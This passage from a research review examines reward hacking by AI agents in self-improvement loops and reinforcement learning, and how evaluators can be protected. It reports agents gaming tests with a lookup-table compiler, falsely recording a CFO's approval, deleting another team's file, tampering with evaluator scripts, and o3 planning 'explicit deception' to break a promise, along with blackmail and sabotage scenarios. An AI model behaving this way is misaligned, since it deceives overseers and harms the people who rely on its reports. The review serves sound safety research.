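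Some agents also misrepresented what they had done. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B had to submit a regulatory return that still needed the chief financial officer's signature. It falsely recorded that he had approved the return by email, submitted it, and reported the approval as fact. The false record helped to justify overriding the check, so this is much stronger evidence of deception than anything in the PostTrainBench cases.

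### Newer agents

PostTrainBench's published agents date from early 2026 and are no longer among the strongest. In October, *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used PostTrainBench's benchmarks to test a more structured method. An agent chooses the datasets and training settings, while a fixed program runs the training and enforces the ban on test data by excluding evaluation data.

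With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the method trained Qwen3-1.7B for six benchmarks at once and averaged 41.1%, compared with 15.4% for the strongest competing method. These averages can't be compared with Opus 4.6's 23.2%, which covers different models and benchmarks. The method achieved a large gain with test data excluded, but Liu and colleagues changed several things together, so the barrier itself may not have improved the score.

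Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest figure in the reported range. Google's newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon scored 18.6% and 8.0%, so models from one developer can differ almost as much as models from different developers.

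One of the most capable public models has the lowest rate, which is further evidence against a simple link between capability and cheating. But the tracker's definition of cheating is broad. As Faisal describes it, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

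A low average can also include a high cheating rate on one kind of task. GPT-6.2 Astra would average 0.8% if it cheated equally rarely in all 25 scenarios, or if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A self-improvement loop often repeats the same kind of task many times, so its designers would need the rate for that kind of task.

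## Whether longer optimization brings more false gains

A self-improvement loop that runs longer has more chances to find changes that raise its score without improving anything else. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from Weco AI, found that the gap between apparent and real success more than doubled between the 10th and the 100th step. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reprints the study in full and examines the same question in much larger programs. Other experiments show that the effect also depends on which score determines the changes the loop keeps.

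### Visible and held-back scores

Zhao and colleagues gave agents code to improve and showed them the results of one set of tests after every edit. They held back a second, more realistic set. The agents could respond only to the visible score, so if that score rose and the held-back score did not, the edits had probably improved the test results but not the code itself. The researchers counted every such run as reward hacking.

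The study used two benchmarks. Each of the 43 tasks from KernelBench was to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed when it ran alone, and the held-back score was the speed of training a whole model with that kernel. The 10 tasks from ALE-Bench were optimization problems, such as scheduling and packing. Their visible score came from a few test cases, and their held-back score came from the full set.

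Three leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) attempted each task three times, with 100 steps per attempt. The visible score rose without a real gain in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs. These rates include runs in which the agent reviewed its own work for signs of hacking. Without that review, the rates were 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench.

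Despite the paper's title, the loop was not recursive, because the agents edited the task code and not their own. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the search produced the false gains without changing the models' motives.

### From 10 steps to 100

On KernelBench, the gap between visible and real success grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. These figures appear in the abstract as the percentage of reward hacking, but in the results section as the share of tasks with a visible speedup minus the share with a real one. That difference can be smaller than the share of tasks with false gains. If 8 of 10 tasks show a visible speedup and 3 have a real one, but one of those 3 has no visible speedup, the difference is 50%, while 60% of the tasks have false gains. This may be why the figure for step 100 is lower than the overall rate of 73.8%.

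Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements and that later steps increasingly exploit the visible test. The two percentages also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a task cannot show a false gain until its visible score has risen, and that takes time. Suppose three-quarters of visible speedups are false at every stage, and every real speedup is also visible. If 35% of tasks show a visible speedup at step 10 and 77% at step 100, the gap between visible and real speedups grows from 26% to 58% of tasks, even though a late speedup is as likely to be real as an early one. Under either explanation, a longer search leaves more tasks with a misleading result, but the code's real performance has not necessarily fallen.

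*SpecBench* tests the same idea on 30 programs that agents build from a specification, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-back tests combine features that the specification already requires. More search did not close the gap between visible and held-back test scores. For several agents, the typical gap grew late in the search, and the worst cases often got worse. When the search followed autoresearch's rule of keeping the best version so far, the typical gap stayed fairly flat.

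One run shows how selection can replace real work with a false gain. OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler for the C language. An early version was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones. Another version contained no compiler. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones, and the search selected it because its visible score was higher.

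### What the gap counts and what it misses

Most false gains are less blatant than the lookup table. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking on ALE-Bench means overfitting, in which the program fits the visible cases too closely and does no better on others. Overfitting breaks no rule, unlike training on forbidden test questions, as the PostTrainBench agents did.

Lack of skill also contributes to the gap. One agent's database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-back ones, because it handled each type of command separately and failed when a query combined them. The researchers do not consider this failure deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models had larger gaps on average, which would be expected if limited ability caused many of the failures.

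On KernelBench, even a real improvement can count as a hack. If an operation takes up 2% of training time and a new kernel performs it 1.5 times as fast, training takes only 0.7% less time. Random variation in the timing could hide a gain that small.

The gap between visible and held-back test scores does not reveal prohibited changes that raise both. For example, an agent that exceeds its limit on computing time may write better code that improves both scores, and the gap would be zero even though the agent had broken the rule.

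Visible and held-back tests can also miss the same faults. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 valid programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of their visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-back ones, and the gap arose mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The held-back tests revealed this only because they included invalid programs.

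Reading the code can be more informative than scoring it on a second set of tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store the test answers in their programs or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases of this, and held-back tests improved detection only minimally. The gap between visible and held-back test scores is therefore a good measure of how much the visible score overstates performance, but it cannot establish how the agent got that score or whether a rule forbade the method.

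### A formula for too much optimization

The idea that a true score can rise and then fall under optimization is older than these agents. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models that answer questions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large scoring model to define the true score. They trained smaller models to imitate it and used those models' scores as the proxy.

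The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the highest-scoring one wins. As *n* grows, the winning answers become less typical of what the model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-*n* they calculated as

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat. With *d* as the square root of this distance, they found that the true score follows

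R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = 2. That corresponds to 4 nats, or about 147 samples.

| Samples (*n*) | Distance in nats | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
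| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

At *d* = 4, selection no longer does better than taking the first answer. But the peak is broad. Any number of samples from about 50 to 500 gives at least 97% of the best true score, so in this example designers would not need to find the exact stopping point.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

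Random error in the proxy can explain why gains are smaller than they look, but simple forms of it cannot explain the decline. If true quality and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, so the true score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

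For reinforcement learning, they found a different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), and a much greater distance for a similar amount of optimization. Distances therefore can't be compared between methods, and the 147 samples in the example can't be used to decide when a coding agent should stop. Best-of-*n* also draws its samples independently, while each step of a self-improvement loop can build on the previous ones.

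### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on human preferences, with no separate scoring model. In these methods too, performance rises and then falls as optimization continues.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the distance formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, gives only an upper limit. It is accurate when the model rarely produces the same answer twice. If a model has only two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. In the worked example, *d* would then stay below 0.84 and never reach the peak.

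*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true score can change as optimization increases: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper presents a theorem that best-of-*n* allows at most one turning point, but the theorem needs a further assumption about how quality varies with the proxy score. Without it, the true score can rise, fall and rise again. Suppose the only good answers are those with proxy scores in the top millionth, or in the top 10% but below the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good answer is about 95% with 50 samples, 2% with 20,000 and nearly 100% with 10 million. A falling true score therefore does not prove that the best version has already appeared.

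The method of optimization matters too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a case with five possible outputs and an initial average true score of 0.31. Best-of-*n* selection raises this average to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as it selects one overrated output more and more often. A more restricted method cannot concentrate entirely on that output and ends at 0.60. With a different error in the proxy, however, the restricted method can end at 0.04. Limiting what a search can reach helps only if the limit happens to exclude the outputs that the proxy overrates.

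How much optimization is safe also depends on the data behind the evaluator. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed that with *M* comparisons and a distance of *K* nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Once the distance moved, *K*, exceeds log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Doubling the useful distance therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on *M* explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak true score.

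In experiments where AI systems optimize other AI systems, longer optimization has brought real gains, no gains or losses, and the score that guides the search may not show which. *VeRO* (2026) gave an agent between 2 and 32 evaluations to improve another agent. Held-out scores stayed flat on two reasoning benchmarks but rose steadily from 0.412 to 0.528 on a simulated customer-service task. In *LLMZero* (2026), where agents search for better ways to train a model, one training phase caused the model's outputs to lose variety. The validation score, which guided the search, kept rising while the hidden test score fell.

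### Asking the agent to check itself

Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy they call retrospection. At certain points in the search, the model reviews the history of its edits and scores to judge whether it has been exploiting the benchmark. If it reports likely hacking, the warning goes into its later prompts. The table shows the average hacking rate across the three models.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
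|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, two of the settings reduced hacking by about 17 and 19 percentage points. Some of that benefit may be due to chance, because there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should work when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Designers who picked the best setting from this table could therefore be selecting a false gain.

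The setting that worked best on KernelBench had the worst result on ALE-Bench, where hacking rose by about 21 points. With only 10 ALE-Bench problems, the smaller differences could easily be random. An overfitted program may also be harder for a model to recognize than a kernel that skips part of its work, because overfitted code can look like a reasonable solution.

Retrospection also leaves the selection rule unchanged, so the search still favors the edit with the highest visible score, even if the model receives a warning about it. Penalizing doubtful answers in the score itself can work better. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the selection method subtracts points from answers that look unfamiliar to the scoring model. True scores then kept improving as the number of samples grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-*n* they rose and then fell, as usual. Nobody has shown that this works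 for a coding agent, whose best ideas may also look unfamiliar.

### Early stopping and fresh tests

These results support stopping when held-back performance no longer improves, but not stopping after a fixed number of steps. The gap on KernelBench was already 26.4% at step 10, so a short search would not have prevented false gains. A limit of a few evaluations would also have given up much of the improvement on *VeRO*'s customer-service task.

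Finding a good stopping point requires some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of them to choose the number of answers in best-of-*n*, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a small audited set to decide when to limit that number. A loop can also run to the end and then return to the version with the best held-back score. In the compiler run, that rule would have selected the genuine compiler over the lookup table.

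Selecting by held-back scores throughout may even reduce hacking over a long run. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a research agent's code over eight days. The agent saw only visible scores while it worked on its tasks, but the loop kept a rewrite only if it improved the average held-back score. The loop accepted seven of 99 rewrites. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible score, so a loop relying on that score would have favored them.

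The researchers then tested the agents on kernel tasks not used in selection. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. This is encouraging, but the drop is only from about 21 to 12 of 38 test cases. It is also unclear which rewrites caused it. One rewrite added a reminder that hidden tests would decide the score, which may have helped on its own.

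Held-back tests become less reliable as a loop reuses them. Suppose 100 versions of an agent are equally good, and random variation in their held-back scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest scorer will appear about 5 points better than it is, and only a fresh test will correct the error. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) describes two runs in which the final version scored lower on an unused test than on the validation tests that had guided the search. Srikanth and colleagues guarded against this by testing their agents on four other benchmarks, and the final agent outperformed the original on all four.

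Updating the evaluator during the search can also help. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing reinforcement learning into *k* stages, each with a scoring model trained on new feedback. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true score rises by β*d* log *k*. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and *d* = 4, one scoring model gives a true score of 2.61, and four successive models give 4. They derived this from their formula and did not test it.

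Showing the agent more tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points for one database task but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

Held-back tests are also reliable only if the agent can't change how they work. In the eight-day run, one hidden scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented the crash. The repair was sensible, but it means code written by the loop could affect the scores used to decide which versions to keep.

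## Reinforcement learning and models that learn to pursue their reward

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, which stay fixed in most of the loops described so far, including Zhao and colleagues' 100-step searches. If training rewards a forbidden action, the model becomes more likely to take it again, perhaps even in later tasks where the action earns no reward.

### How training turns a rare action into a habit

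In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and a grader scores each one. The training program then adjusts the weights so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose that a share π of the attempts break a rule, and that these score *g* points more than the others. A rule-breaking attempt then beats the group's average by (1 − π)*g*, and a compliant attempt falls short of it by π*g*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, borrows an idea from population genetics. Each batch of training strengthens or weakens a behavior in proportion to how common it is, multiplied by how far it scores above or below the average. Applying this to both kinds of attempt gives the change in the log-odds of a violation, *L* = log(π/(1 − π)):

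d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη*g*π(1 − π)

Here κη is a single constant that describes how fast the training method learns. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half the attempts break the rule but only about 0.01 when 1% do, so a rare violation spreads slowly at first. The table's times for rarer violations come from the equation, assuming that a violation that starts at 10% needs 100 batches to reach 50%.

| Share of attempts at the start | Batches needed to reach 50% |
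|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 814 |
| 0.1% | 7,625 |

A violation that starts at 1% takes 714 of its 814 batches to reach 10%, so developers who check a model early in training could see almost nothing wrong.

A penalty can make *g* negative, in which case training makes the violation rarer. Reinforcement learning averages over many attempts, so an expected penalty can work even though it may fail in a loop that keeps only the highest scorer.

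The Beam developers fitted the learning constant on one training run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They also used these predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting. These habits are much milder than breaking a rule, but no term in the equation depends on whether a behavior is allowed.

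The equation describes averages and works less well for very rare actions, because training cannot reward an action the model never tries. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in a puzzle world. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned the action was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action won. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning it.

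For example, if an action appears in 0.1% of attempts and always wins, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing it. Training would need about 2,200 groups to reach an expected 35 wins. This threshold varied with learning rate and model size, and no model exceeded 85 million parameters, so 35 may not apply to much larger models. But if the all-or-nothing pattern still holds for them, two training runs with identical rules could produce one model that routinely breaks a rule and another that never does.

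What the model learned before reinforcement learning also matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked changes inside several models during training and found that they were small, gradual and concentrated in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered around 80% of the benefit of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the models already had. Reinforcement learning may also bring out an existing tendency to exploit tests.

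### From rewarded shortcuts to other misconduct

A model that earns reward by cheating on one test might learn only that trick, or it might learn to cheat in general. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a June 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, was an early demonstration of the second possibility. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, models trained in simpler settings went on to hack their own reward system. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will leave its reward code alone just because they never rewarded it for editing that code.

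Later experiments put the loophole in the training environment itself. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four games, each with a different weakness. One allowed reward tampering, and another involved self-evaluation. Models often learned to exploit these weaknesses without being told to. The equation above would predict this for any loophole that increases reward and that the model occasionally finds.

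Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that rewarding a model for behavior its developers did not intend can make it misbehave in situations unlike those in training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) lists deception and research sabotage among the behaviors that reward hacking could spread to.

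One explanation is that the effect of rewarding a shortcut depends on whether the model represents it as something its developers would object to. If it does, the reward also reinforces acting against their wishes, and that habit can carry over to other tasks. A model that takes a shortcut its developers asked for is following instructions, so the reward doesn't reinforce the same habit.

In inoculation prompting, the training prompt requests the unwanted behavior. In one experiment described by Anthropic, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on programming tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating. The model did not learn to cheat. Højmark and colleagues regard the method as a partial remedy because it can still lead to unwanted behavior in other situations.

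These results suggest that a ban can backfire if designers state it during training but do not enforce it. Suppose the prompt forbids editing the tests, but the grader gives full marks to a model that edits them. Training then rewards the model for disobeying an explicit instruction, which may teach it something worse than it would have learned without the ban. Designers who cannot yet enforce a rule in a training environment may do better to leave it out of the prompt or fix the environment first.

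### When o3 believed its grader and developers disagreed

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides.

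Each comparison used two copies of a model. One copy read that the grader favors list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other read the opposite. Both then worked on the same coding tasks. If the first copy used comprehensions much more often than the second, the model was following its grader's preference over the users'.

The researchers needed documents in which the two authorities disagreed, because a model taught only one authority's preference could assume that the other shared it. In early trials, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it only that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it used comprehensions.

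To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader.

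They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the law, the results changed comparatively little. This suggests that training had made the model more responsive to its grader rather than to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests but uneven on the other two.

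The most striking result came from a test in which the model, to get a coding task done, had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted file-editing tool. It then had to choose between keeping the promise and using the tool to finish. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

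| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The effect was also much larger in the late version in a second test, where the model could complete its task by falsifying a report.

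The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. It had apparently been acting as if finishing the task was what counted, and only the belief that the grader valued honesty changed its behavior much. This is partly good news for designers, because the model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted it to. But a rule that holds for this reason could fail as soon as the model decides that nobody is grading it or that the grader has missed something.

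Some of these runs are better evidence of deception than the removal of the log markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In an example the researchers selected, the late version recalled that the leadership objected to broken commitments and predicted that honesty would fail the grader's tests. It described its plan as "explicit deception", promised to follow a rule with the intent to mislead the supervisor, and then broke the rule.

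The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. In the comprehension test, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that specific way of cheating.

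All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of o3, mostly on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the independent researcher vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this growth in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

Olmo's training may never have produced the tendency, which would fit Turner's objection that models need not come to pursue reward. Alternatively, the invented documents may not have changed Olmo's beliefs in a way that affected its work. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times, and they warn that this makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret. The finding is therefore convincing for this o3 run, but it is too early to generalize it to all reinforcement learning.

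### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning strengthens a shortcut specific to one environment only when the model trains in that environment. Working out what the grader checks can earn reward in almost every environment, so developers have reason to expect that varied training will favor this more general strategy.

The batch numbers from the earlier table show how this could work. Suppose developers can run at most 8,000 batches, and that in every environment 1% of attempts use a local shortcut and 0.1% try to work out what the grader checks. Both strategies gain the same number of points.

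With only one environment, the local shortcut reaches 50% after 814 batches, while the general strategy is still rare. If the developers divide the 8,000 batches among 20 environments, each environment gets 400, and its local shortcut rises only from 1% to about 2%. The general strategy is reinforced in all 20 environments and passes 50% after about 7,600 batches in total. The example assumes that everything the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others, but in practice only some of it would.

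*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning that starts out rarer can still become dominant if training is more varied. Each tenfold drop in its initial share multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor. Højmark and colleagues expect the same tendency in real models, because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments.

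Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how features of training make a trait more or less common. If developers could identify the training pressure behind a forbidden behavior, they could remove that pressure instead of punishing the behavior each time it appears.

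Varied training is also the usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson, because it adds situations in which that lesson fails. For example, a model that runs to the right because the coin was always there will do badly once the coin is moved. Varied training may not correct a reward-seeking model, because it scores well in every new situation where it correctly guesses what the grader will reward.

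### Training a model to accept a prohibition

If a model can learn to care about its grader, it might also learn to care about a rule and follow it even when breaking it would benefit the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of teaching this restraint. In the test scenarios, Claude had a strong goal that it could advance by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

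The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after further training on different material.

| Added training material | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
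| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behavior helped much less than examples that also gave reasons. The advice material was the most efficient, even though it least resembled the test. In the advice material, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude explained how to handle the situation. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

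Training on the advice material also improved Claude's results on a broader audit, while training on dilemmas close to the test had little effect outside the test. Training a model not to tamper with its evaluator could fail in the same way if the examples are too narrow. Thousands of examples in which the model declines to edit a scoring script might teach it to leave scoring scripts alone, but not log files, test data or the rule that selects versions.

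In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. In further tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning used environments designed to make the model harmless, so it rewarded behavior that the documents already encouraged.

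A prohibition comes under pressure when training rewards breaking it. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. The equation for the spread of a behavior suggests why. Teaching a rule can make violations rarer at the start, but training will still strengthen them if *g* remains positive. In the earlier table, half the attempts break the rule by batch 814 if violations start at 1% of attempts, and by batch 7,625 if they start at 0.1%. Teaching the rule could still be enough if training ends before then, or if violations become so rare that training never rewards one.

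Research on whether models retain what they learn from documents has produced mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear once a model went through reasoning training. On tests of realistic conversations and agent tasks, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones.

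The two projects used different models and documents, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But OpenAI's result means that developers should test whether a model still follows a rule after the last stage of training, not just after the stage that taught the rule.

Training a model to follow rules can also have side effects. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of the small model gpt-oss-20b to have a particular character, partly through reinforcement learning based on a constitution. None gave extremely misaligned answers, but between 15.0% and 40.5% of their answers showed subtler signs of misalignment, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Some of these answers were politically sensitive, which is less worrying than a willingness to do harm. In another test, two versions sent confidential documents to an outside address, which the original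 model declined to do.

Penalizing violations is the obvious alternative to teaching a rule, but Hu and colleagues point out that penalizing the violations a monitor detects can teach a model to commit ones the monitor misses.

### What is different in a self-improvement loop

In loops that keep the model's weights fixed, reinforcement learning matters mainly through the tendencies the model acquired in earlier training. These tendencies determine how often it proposes forbidden edits in the first round. If 0.1% of its proposals include a forbidden edit, the chance of at least one in 80 proposals is about 8%. If earlier training has raised the rate to 5%, the chance is about 98%.

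The o3 experiments relied on false beliefs that researchers had implanted. A self-improvement loop can create a conflict without them, because its designers often tell the agent to maximize a score and also forbid some ways of doing it. A model that has learned to favor what its grader rewards would be more likely to make a forbidden edit that raises its score.

Such a model might also pursue things other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one case in a larger family of motivations, and not an especially privileged one. In a self-improvement loop, an agent might care about whether its version survives, which would give it a reason to tamper with the archive or the selection rule even if it couldn't tamper with the score itself.

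The risk is greater in loops that also change the weights. An agent that chooses the training data or the reward for its successor can pass on a habit without leaving a suspicious line in the successor's code, so an audit like the one by Wang and colleagues could miss it. The o3 study followed a single training run that people had designed. Because it did not follow a series of models that each helped to train the next, it cannot show whether reward-seeking would grow or fade from one generation to another.

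Researchers could test part of this with existing models. They could run the same self-improvement loop with two versions of a model proposing the changes, one from early in reinforcement learning and one from late, and make the same forbidden edit available to both. They would then repeat both runs with an evaluator that gives no points for the edit, and tell the models so. If the late version tried the edit more often than the early one, but only when the edit earned points, reinforcement learning would have made the model more willing to break the rule for a higher score.

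## Keeping the evaluator out of the system's reach

Training can make a model more willing to edit its evaluator, but the edit raises the score only if the loop runs the edited code. Designers can therefore compute the official score elsewhere, with a copy of the evaluator that the agent cannot change. Atinafu and Cohen measured how well this works, and several newer systems use the same idea.

### Locking the evaluator, the test data or both

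Atinafu and Cohen's benchmark, RewardHackingAgents, has three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging whether sentences are positive or negative. In each run, an agent receives a fresh folder with training code, data and an evaluation script, and proposes edits to raise the test score. It can cheat by changing the evaluation script or by letting the training code read the test data.

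The benchmark compares two scores. The reported score comes from the script in the agent's folder, including any edits, and the true score comes from reference code. When the evaluator is locked, that reference code is an untouched copy stored outside the folder. A difference between the scores counts as cheating only if there is further evidence, such as a changed script or a logged read of the test files. The scores differed in 11 of 240 unlocked control episodes in which the agent changed nothing.

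Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks, which always tried both kinds of cheating, and ordinary agents, which they had asked only to improve the score.

| What was locked | Scripted evaluator changes that succeeded | Scripted test-data reads that succeeded | Ordinary episodes compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
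| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each partial lock blocked one route and left the other open to the scripted attacks, which follows almost directly from the design. The ordinary agents never read the test data during training, so locking the evaluator alone was enough to stop them. Designers who lock only the route their agents have used so far are relying on later agents not to try the other one.

Locking the evaluator increased the median runtime of ordinary episodes by 25% to 31%. In the control episodes, locking both routes added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that active agents trigger, so the clean copy itself adds little runtime.

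### An attempt rate of exactly one half

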